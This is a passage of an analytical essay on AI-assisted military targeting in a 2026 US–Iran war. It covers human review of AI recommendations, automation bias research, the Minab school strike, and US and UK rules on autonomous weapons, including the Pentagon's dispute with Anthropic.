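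Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list this pressure among the risks of decision-support systems. AI doesn't speed up every step equally, and leaders impressed by the fast steps may underestimate the people and time that good judgment requires. Witnesses at a September hearing in Washington raised a similar worry, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

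Removing the review saves ten minutes per strike in either case. If the concern is volume, as it is for the officer facing 60 targets an hour, adding reviewers would solve the problem. Giving each of the first day's 1,000 targets in Iran a ten-minute review would take about 167 hours, or 21 officers on eight-hour shifts. Having three people check every target would take 63 officers. The United States had about 50,000 service members in the region. Far fewer officers have the right training and authority, but being a few dozen short is a poor reason to stop checking targets.

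An army could also use some of the saved time for better reviews. If the software took half a minute and human review took 30 minutes, the cycle would still take just over half of the original hour. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest a similar choice for supply planning, where staff could use the saved time to respond sooner or to examine more alternatives.

### When ten minutes decide a strike

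More reviewers can't help if a single target will leave before the review ends. Suppose a cruise missile needs 20 minutes to reach a mobile launcher and arrives 20.5 minutes after detection without review, or 30.5 minutes with it. The review makes the strike fail only if the launcher leaves between those two times, since a launcher that leaves earlier escapes either way and one that stays longer is hit either way.

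How often that happens depends on the enemy's habits, which an army can study. If most crews stay for 25 minutes, the review would make many strikes arrive too late. Commanders could then keep an armed aircraft five minutes away, so that a reviewed strike would arrive in 15.5 minutes. They could also launch a retargetable missile and finish the review during its flight, at the risk of wasting the missile.

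Ten minutes hardly ever matter when the target is a headquarters building or a weapons factory. Most of the American targets in Iran were not dynamic, and some of the bombers that struck them flew round trips of more than 30 hours from the United States.

Fast strikes may still have given US forces an important advantage early in the war. Caine said on 10 March that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 per cent and ballistic missile attacks by 90 per cent since the war began. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, published by the Arms Control Association, reports that American officials value Maven because it lets US forces strike again before Iran rebuilds what it has lost. The fall in attacks fits this explanation, but Iran may also have been saving its missiles, and the public figures aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

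### Planning, ammunition and the end of the list

Most planned American air strikes go through a 72-hour cycle. Commanders set priorities, staff choose targets and match them with weapons, and planners then assign aircraft, crews, tankers and radio frequencies. The target list closes 36 hours before the flying begins, because one late addition can force changes throughout the plan. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks was repeatedly frustrated by waits of three or four days for strikes on targets his staff had already prepared. A few aircraft stand by for urgent targets, but too few to replace dozens of planned strikes.

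Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could speed up steps that take 60 of the cycle's 72 hours. The other 12 go to objectives and guidance from commanders. If those 60 hours of steps ran 100 times faster, the cycle would take 12.6 hours. This is the same 5.7-fold gain as in the strike example, because software again speeds up steps that take five-sixths of the time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect a smaller gain in practice. Software could schedule the aircraft in minutes, but people would still need a few hours to review and revise the schedule, and experienced crews would still have to plan the attacks. No such system yet exists for the whole cycle, mainly because much of the necessary data sits in slides and spreadsheets that units keep in their own formats.

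Ammunition supply can also limit the pace. Suppose an artillery unit has 300 shells and receives 240 more each day. At ten shells an hour it can fire indefinitely. If software finds enough targets for 60 an hour, the unit runs short in six hours and after that can average only ten. The faster fire might win a battle, but over a week deliveries limit how much the unit can fire. The software may then be most useful for helping officers choose which targets are worth a shell. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would therefore extend Maven to ammunition supply, where staff still gather much of the information by voice, email and chat.

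A fast force can also run out of targets worth striking. On 11 March, after 5,500 strikes, President Trump reportedly said there was "practically nothing left to target" in Iran. American forces struck about 7,500 more targets in the next four weeks. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by July Cooper had told Washington the target list was "mostly exhausted". Someone had kept deciding that more places were worth bombing. A faster kill chain made those decisions easier to carry out but did not help anyone judge whether they were wise.

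Cooper considers the campaign a military success that within 40 days badly weakened Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. But in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. As in the dispute over the island, destroying targets quickly didn't determine when the two governments would accept terms.

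## What human approval of AI recommendations achieves

The effect of human approval depends on how many AI recommendations people reject and how often they are right to do so. If an officer approves every recommendation, a ten-minute review only delays the strikes by ten minutes. But a low rejection rate doesn't prove that nobody is checking, because a commander known for sending back weak files may receive better ones. Admiral Cooper has said that people make the final decision to strike, as a Council on Foreign Relations discussion of the Iran war noted, but armed forces rarely disclose how many recommendations those people reject or how often they are right.

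### When a reviewer does more good than harm

Suppose software recommends 1,000 strikes, and 100 of them are mistakes. The officer rejects half of the mistakes and 2 per cent of the sound recommendations, so she prevents 50 wrongful strikes and lets 18 real targets go. If a wrongful strike is four times as bad as a missed target, as in the launcher example, her review is clearly worthwhile.

The developers then improve the software until only ten recommendations in 1,000 are mistakes. After months of seeing it get things right, the officer relaxes. She now rejects one of the ten mistakes and about five of the 990 sound recommendations (0.5 per cent). Preventing one wrongful strike makes up for four missed targets, but her rejections miss about five, so her review does slightly more harm than good.

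Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those mistakes that the reviewer catches, and *r* the share of sound recommendations that she rejects. With *W* and *M* again as the harms of a wrongful strike and a missed target, review improves the result when

*e* × *c* × *W* > (1 − *e*) × *r* × *M*.

The army is still much better off with the new software, because only nine wrongful strikes get past the officer instead of 50. She prevents fewer wrongful strikes than before, both because there are fewer mistakes to catch and because she catches a smaller share of them.

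Her lapse is an example of automation bias, or following a machine's wrong advice out of over-reliance on it. She might approve a strike on a bus that the software has labelled a launcher. She might also overlook a launcher in plain view because the software hasn't marked it, which researchers call an error of omission. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right.

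Reviewers seem to catch a smaller share of mistakes when a system makes fewer of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Trust in the system is only part of the reason. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools, with no machine to advise them. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner, and an officer looking for the one bad target in 100 is in much the same position.

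### Cadets, civilians and unidentified aircraft

Few experiments on these mistakes have involved military people. Kahn and colleagues ran one in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course.

Each cadet had to say whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile, going by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones. They had ten or seven seconds to look, and in some of the harder rounds they couldn't see one of the three features.

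After giving a first answer, a cadet usually received advice attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The adviser was described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was randomly right or wrong. The cadet could then keep or change the answer. In some rounds, cadets instead read that their team couldn't reach them, and their first answer stood.

For comparison, Kahn and colleagues used 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022 as part of a nine-country survey. The results below for AI advice cover only the easier rounds, in which everyone could see enough to work out the right answer.

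| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answers in practice** | 77% | 52% |
| **Followed wrong AI advice, share of all rounds with AI advice** | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| **Followed wrong AI advice, estimated share of rounds with wrong advice** | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| **Did not switch to right AI advice, share of all rounds with AI advice** | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent look low because they are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about one time in 12 and the public nearly one time in five. The second pair of estimates adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI, so these factors don't explain the difference between the two groups.

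The practice scores are still a reason for caution. With only two possible answers, the public's 52 per cent is barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, even from a source that may be wrong.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice about equally often, and far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This finding is much weaker because they counted a person as rejecting right advice whenever the person didn't switch to it, and the totals suggest that they included people who had agreed with the AI from the start. About 44 per cent of all rounds included AI advice, so roughly 519 of the 236 cadets' 1,180 easier rounds should have included it. The table's percentages for cadets are based on 516 rounds, so hardly any seem to have been left out. If the advice was right in half of them and the cadets' first answers were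 right as often as in practice, then in about 200 of the 229 supposed rejections the cadet kept an answer that the AI had confirmed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The finding is probably weak evidence about algorithm aversion in either group.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. Comparable members of the public barely responded to either description. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-calibrated trust. An army would want officers to treat equipment that has passed its tests this way, but in this experiment the tested adviser was as likely to be wrong as the untested one. Officers who rely on such labels therefore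 depend on the quality of the testing behind them.

Training may explain why the cadets did better, but the experiment can't establish this. The cadets were volunteers from a selective academy, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when many more people had used AI. No lives depended on the answers, and the survey couldn't detect errors of omission because participants never had a chance to change an answer without first receiving advice. The adviser was also wrong half the time, which is very different from the earlier example, where the officer got into trouble with a system that was wrong once in 100 cases.

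### What nine countries add

The full 2022 survey, which Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published in 2024, tested 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Britain, China and Russia. They found that reliance on AI rose and then levelled off as people knew more about it. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and those with the most had better-calibrated trust. A short introductory course could therefore make an officer more likely to follow bad advice, if it gives her confidence in the system without teaching her how it fails.

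The cadets fit this pattern, since they scored well above the public on every measure of background in AI. They were also more sceptical, with more of them disagreeing than agreeing that AI is more accurate than people, while the comparable public leaned clearly the other way. But background in AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice in the West Point analysis, which leaves open what the academy is doing right. This doesn't refute the earlier finding, because a straight-line estimate can miss a curve and there were few experts at the far end of it. Only 25 of the 9,000 adults answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

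### A cruiser in 1988 and missile batteries in 2003

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with their own.

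The US Navy's investigation supports a slightly different version. Aegis had recorded that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian identification signal. Crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a military signal. The large screens in front of him didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to read the altitude from a smaller display and call it out. The captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner had taken off. He seems never to have had the chance to weigh the Aegis data against the crew's reports, because the data reached him through the crew. Better displays might have helped him more than greater trust in the computer.

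On 23 March 2003, the software of an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait wrongly classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal wasn't reaching the battery, probably because the equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry found that the software's criteria for such a missile were too broad, and that the crew's training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms.

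Ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Scharre's book *Army of None*, the system had reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to be ready. Nobody gave an order to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as it could. The officer was on the loop but didn't know the system was about to fire.

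The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate), it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would have been false, even though it classified 99.99 per cent of sorties correctly.

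Telling crews to trust their systems more might have saved the airliner in 1988, but it would have made the accidents of 2003 more likely. Crews needed to know when to doubt the system, and that depends on both the system and what else is in the sky.

### Twenty seconds for a name

The dispute over Lavender's ratings of people in Gaza is partly about how long Israeli officers looked at each name. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that some spent about 20 seconds, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. One officer told him that he added nothing except a stamp of approval. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that military rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

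In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues say early reports of decisions in seconds were likely incorrect. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and argue, much as Lindsay does, that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were prepared to accept. They set the wider controversy aside, so this is a judgment about others' reporting rather than new evidence. Without records of when officers opened each file and what they decided, outsiders can't determine how common the 20-second reviews were.

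Both explanations could be true of the same operation. Suppose a list of 100 names contains ten errors. An officer who only checks that the target is a man will catch a wrongly listed woman but miss every wrongly listed man. If the commander then accepts weaker evidence and the list grows to 200 names with 40 errors, the same check lets through about four times as many errors. A longer review would help if the officer had other evidence, such as a recent photograph or a second source, but would add very little if the officer had only the rating that put the man on the list.

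Review time itself is easy to estimate if an army discloses its numbers. If *R* reviewers each work *H* hours, *N* targets arrive in that time and *k* people must check each one, then

minutes per check = 60 × *R* × *H* / (*k* × *N*).

An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could approve 180 an hour. The table applies the formula to the pace of American strikes in Iran, assuming eight-hour shifts and one reviewer per target. The reviewer numbers are invented because the Pentagon hasn't disclosed the real ones.

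| Reviewers | First day (1,000 targets) | Later daily average (280 targets) |
|---|---|---|
| **5** | 2.4 min | 8.6 min |
| **20** | 9.6 min | 34 min |
| **100** | 48 min | 171 min |

Requiring two people to check each target would halve these times. The first column is a worst case, since planners could have checked many of the opening targets in the weeks before the war.

### The school in Minab

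On that first day, 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and its grounds. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts differ, but most of the dead were children. A preliminary US military inquiry reportedly found the United States responsible and traced the strike to outdated targeting data. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) responded to these reports by calling the use of such data a failure to take all feasible precautions.

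The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and its building had once been inside the base. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the two was built sometime between 2013 and 2016, Air Force Times reports. The school had a website and was active on social media. A play area appears on Google Earth from 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

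An intelligence analyst for the US military had flagged the change in 2019, but the note never reached the people who needed it because the relevant computer systems didn't exchange data. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, describes the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures investigators found.

Accounts differ on whether the human reviewers had reason to doubt the target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* pointed out in March that reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to do so. Comparing new satellite photographs with old ones would have shown the walls and the separate entrance, but it was unclear whether anyone had asked for this comparison. In July three people told CNN that the targeting platform had contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials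 had ignored them for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If they are right, the software's warnings gave reviewers a reason to doubt the target.

AI's part in the strike remains uncertain. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. It also reported that Claude helps to identify points of interest but doesn't create targets directly. Semafor's sources blamed people. In September, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed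 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) repeats this list, but its title claims much more than the list supports.

No published inquiry has found that AI caused the strike. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, but an official quoted by Egypt Independent said that the failures went back years and needed further examination. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff to keep the report closed until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said that month that he believed a human had made the final decision, but he was not describing the inquiry's findings.

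The officials' list and CNN's account are compatible. Staff may have shown automation bias by relying too much on the software when it proposed a target, and also disregarded its correct warning that the evidence was old. Both errors would then have contributed to the same strike. But this is only a possible reading of leaks, and the outdated record could also have misled people using paper maps.

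More review time might not have saved the school. Even with 48 minutes, two or three reviewers who looked only at the old record would all have seen a naval facility. By the standard of whether a person's choice can change what happens, they had the authority to stop the strike but no reason to use it unless they acted on the warnings.

A congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 produced few new facts. The notice for the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses from universities, research institutes and human rights organisations, and nobody from the command that ran the campaign. Oliverio reports that the witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The Minab case supports the warning, whatever the inquiry concludes about AI. Congress also had little information of its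 own. Early in the war Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS for *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* that he couldn't tell whether a person was always involved in approving strikes, and that he wasn't looking for that kind of detail.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This is a sensible use of software, which can compare the date of every record with the newest image of the site faster than an analyst can check one. But if officials ignored the earlier warnings, they may ignore additional ones too. The system could instead block a target from moving forward until someone had checked the old record, which would make it harder to rush.

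### Checks that help, and the time they take

An officer can give her own answer before she sees the machine's. Everyone in the West Point experiment did this, so the experiment doesn't show how much the practice helps. Zana Buçinca and two colleagues at Harvard tested it in 2021 with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. One group had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, another had to wait half a minute for it, and a third saw it only if they asked. Overall, people in these three groups followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the suggestion immediately with an explanation. They also tended to like the systems less, so officers in a busy headquarters might be tempted to switch such a feature off.

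The time needed depends on the task. Identifying an aircraft took the cadets ten seconds or less. If an unaided identification takes ten minutes, an army could require one for 100 of 1,000 targets, chosen at random. That would take about 17 hours of work, or roughly an eight-hour shift for each of two officers. These checks wouldn't directly prevent mistakes among the other 900 targets, but they would show how often the officers and the software disagree.

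Having the software explain its recommendations is a popular alternative, but it may do harm. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which suggests that explanations can encourage misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. Explanations also take time to read. A reviewer who has 2.4 minutes per target and spends one minute on the explanation has 1.4 minutes left to look at the evidence.

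Training doesn't add time to a strike. The cadets' results are encouraging, though they don't show which part of West Point's teaching helped, if any did. The Patriot accidents suggest that crews need to practise recognising false alarms, so some exercises need to include cases where the system reports high confidence but is wrong.

Reviewers become careless when errors are rare, so planting false files among the real ones can keep them alert. Wolfe's team later found that volunteers missed fewer rare objects if they regularly did short sessions, with feedback, in which the objects were common. Airports use a related method, projecting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. Adding one false file to every 20 real ones would make an army's reviews take about 5 per cent longer. The system would have to remove each false file before it could become an order, so it would be safest to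 start in an exercise. Planted files would also let the army measure the share of mistakes its officers catch, which it can't learn from approvals alone.

The same 2025 review found that the most effective designs made people engage critically with the software's output and verify it independently. To check a building, for example, an analyst could compare new satellite images with old ones. If each site took an hour, 1,000 sites would take 25 analysts a 40-hour week. There is usually time for that in a planned attack on fixed targets. For a mobile launcher, the best independent evidence may be live video from a drone.

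In July 2026 members of both parties in the House of Representatives proposed a bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026). An old database entry like the one for Minab could meet that requirement, so the second source would also need to be recent.

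## Whether law and policy can keep a place for humans

The House bill on second sources assumes that a person will check each AI-generated target, but US weapons policy has never required such a check in every case. In 2026 the Pentagon, Congress and one of the Pentagon's AI suppliers fought over how much human checking the policy should require and who may change the rules.

### What the American directive requires

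The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), treats weapons differently depending on the role a person still has in using them.

| Kind of weapon | What a person does | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| **Semi-autonomous** | Selects the target, or a specific group of targets, for the weapon to engage | Not required |
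| **Operator-supervised autonomous** | Watches a weapon that selects and engages targets, and can stop it | Not required for defending bases, crewed vessels and vehicles, or deployed drones against incoming weapons and other objects; otherwise required |
| **Autonomous** | Activates the weapon, which needs no further human action | Required, except for non-lethal means such as jamming, used against equipment |

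A weapon that needs the senior review goes through it twice. The Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. The heads of policy and acquisition and the vice chairman must approve it again before troops can use it. Tests must give these officials confidence that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended, and stop the attack or get an operator's input if it can't.

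The officials must repeat the review if a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings become substantially different from those they approved. This rule suited weapons that changed every few years. A drone whose makers install a new vision model every month might need a new review each month or none at all, depending on what counts as a substantial difference.

Under the directive, the people who command and operate a weapon must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, according to Just Security, because the right level of judgment varies with the situation. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. She thinks the directive requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use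 a weapon. On her reading, once someone has assessed the surroundings and decided to deploy the weapon, it can operate by itself, without a person approving each strike.

The drone that searched an empty desert for a radar would probably meet this standard, and one that searched a whole province for a week might too, if senior officials considered that appropriate. So the directive makes a few senior people think hard about a weapon before anyone uses it, but it guarantees much less about the moment of attack. According to Just Security, the natural reading is that the United States doesn't currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, though the Pentagon has never directly confirmed this.

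The directive doesn't apply to cyber operations, mines or systems that aren't weapons. The last exclusion seems to include Maven. In the example of the 500 filmed vehicles, the directive would cover the missile but not the software that discarded 480 vehicles and ranked the rest. This is a large gap, because American forces in Iran used AI mainly to find and rank targets.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. Basumallik and colleagues report that Congress now requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of a waiver within 30 days, giving the reasons for it and how long it is likely to last. The Pentagon must also brief the committees on any change to the directive and report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves. These requirements do not give the committees a veto.

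### When a target group scatters

The line between the first and third kinds of weapon depends on what it means for a person to select a target. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, which raises the question of whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one.

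At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in an area of more than 300 square kilometres. The drones may find other tanks there, or tractors. An officer selected the formation, but if the swarm searches the whole area, software decides which vehicles belong to that formation. The drones might need two senior reviews, or none if the Pentagon treats the search as part of the officer's original selection.

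Just Security recommends clarifying such cases. This would probably do more to preserve the human role than a more ambitious definition of judgment. A rule could, for example, make the selection expire after ten minutes or once the tanks leave a marked area. An officer would then know what she had authorised, and an investigator could check whether the drones had kept to it.

### Britain's version

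The British government's standard for weapons that identify, select and attack targets is "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase from *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 Ministry of Defence policy paper. The ministry has also said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop them.

Whether that is stricter than American policy depends on the definition of "fully autonomous". If the phrase covers only weapons without context-appropriate human involvement, the ministry's promise not to build them adds nothing to its own standard, which already forbids them. In 2023 a House of Lords committee recommended that the government adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined. Like the American standard, the British one allows people to exercise control beforehand by limiting where, when and against what a weapon may operate.

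Britain's plans for targeting will make "involvement" harder to define than its plans for drones will. The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, at a cost of more than £1 billion, to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services. A satellite might find a target that a jet, a drone or a cyber unit then attacks. The government presents this as a way to make decisions faster, and people could still make them. But involvement could mean that an officer chooses between weapons, or that she confirms a pairing the network has already made. In the first case her choice could often change what happens, but in the second it might not.

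British rules make it somewhat clearer who is responsible. Instructions the ministry issued in November 2024 require defence organisations to appoint senior officers to answer for their use of AI. This helps meet the tracing condition, which requires someone to both understand a system and accept responsibility for it. But it doesn't ensure that those officers know about a particular strike.

### "Any lawful use"

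On 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the order implied the department was reassessing its earlier restraints. American law has no general ban on autonomous weapons, so a supplier that accepts these terms also agrees to let its models be used in such weapons, as long as each attack complies with the law of war.

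The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove two limits from its terms, which barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. Anthropic refused, and on 26 February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his reasons. He argued that current models weren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that using them this way would endanger civilians and American troops. He accepted partly autonomous weapons, thought that fully autonomous ones might one day be essential for defence, and offered to help make them more reliable. His objection to surveillance was more a matter of principle. AI can assemble scattered records, each harmless by itself and often legal to buy, into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

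Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use, and that existing law and policy already covered both. They objected to letting a company decide what the armed forces could do. Unlike a supplier's executives, an elected government answers to voters for its wars, and officers can't base plans on a tool that its maker might withhold mid-operation.

Anthropic and its customer both had a point. Anthropic knew more than its customer about how its models fail, and a manufacturer acts responsibly when it warns against using its product for a dangerous purpose. But a company's terms of service are a poor place for a rule about who may kill, because the company can change them when it needs the money and the customer can switch to another supplier.

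On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for spying or sabotage. American forces attacked Iran the next day, while Maven was still running Claude.

That same night OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. The published wording permits all lawful purposes but bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the policies in force when it was signed, so later policy changes wouldn't loosen it. But the policy at the time was the 2023 directive, which doesn't require a person to approve each strike.

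Anthropic sued in March and won one early ruling but lost another. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and the supply-chain designation because she thought the government was probably punishing the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, under another law, while it considered the case. The rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work for other agencies.

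Neither ruling gave suppliers a right to keep limits on autonomous weapons in their contracts. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude and choose a more permissive supplier. A complete victory for Anthropic would therefore protect a company from retaliation for refusing to drop such limits, but the government's own rules would still determine the human role.

### The order to rewrite the directive

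On 5 June, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update those rules, which are set out in Directive 3000.09. The order was part of a national security memorandum on speeding up the use of AI in intelligence and war. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version of the directive appears to have been published by early December.

A rewrite of the directive could strengthen the human role by settling cases like the scattered tanks and extending the reviews to targeting software. It could also weaken that role by widening the exemptions, for instance to let supervised weapons attack as well as defend without senior review. The Pentagon can make either change without a vote in Congress, although it would have to brief the defence committees within 30 days. A directive binds officers very effectively, but its main weakness as a safeguard is that the department's leaders can change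 it when it gets in their way.

Congress has already ordered some work on standards, but on a much slower schedule. Basumallik and colleagues explain that last year's defence act gives a Pentagon team until June 2027 to develop a common way of assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess the department's major systems. Hegseth wants to field new commercial models within 30 days of their release. A model released in January 2026 could therefore be in use for almost two years before its assessment was due, and by then its developer would probably have replaced it.

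The assessments also cover only systems with at least 500 users a year. Maven qualifies with more than 100,000, but a specialised tool that 40 officers use to choose targets may not. Such a tool could do more harm than an office assistant with thousands of users.

### What the Senate committee proposed

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for a draft of the annual defense bill that would put the main requirements into law, where a defense secretary could not remove them (Breaking Defense, 2026). Much of the language on AI came from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. Parts also came from Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

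The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, as Liang describes it, adds requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and end an attack, and take manual control if the system fails. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, the review process would cover "AI capabilities" as well as autonomous weapons, so the draft may apply to targeting software that the directive leaves out.

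Nobody can stop a jammed drone once its radio link has failed. A requirement that operators be able to intervene would forbid such drones if read strictly, but a looser reading would require only that people can intervene while the link works. The Pentagon would probably prefer the looser reading, and Liang points out that the draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

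The draft relies heavily on the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which would have to confirm that systems work as expected against a real enemy. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds, so little testing might happen even if Congress passes the requirement.

Another provision would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the skills its people need in war. Human intervention depends on those skills. An officer who has never matched weapons to targets without software may not notice when the software does it badly, and won't be much use if she has to take over.

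The draft would prohibit, without exception, the use of AI for any decision to start a nuclear launch or detonation. This would give legal force in the United States to a principle that Biden and Xi had affirmed only in a political statement. The ban doesn't cover the choice of nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had wanted to include, so a president could still order a launch against targets that software had chosen.

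The House committee's version told the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but left the details to the department. In the summer, Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate's provisions would become law. On 8 December, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise text of the whole bill for the two chambers.

### A command for autonomous warfare

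While Congress worked on the bill, Hegseth began to build an organisation around autonomous weapons. On 30 September he announced Autonomous Warfare Command, which Peniston (*Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026) describes as the military's 12th combatant command. Combatant commands are the top-level headquarters that direct American forces, such as the one for the Middle East. Vincent (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have an initial force ready by 1 October.

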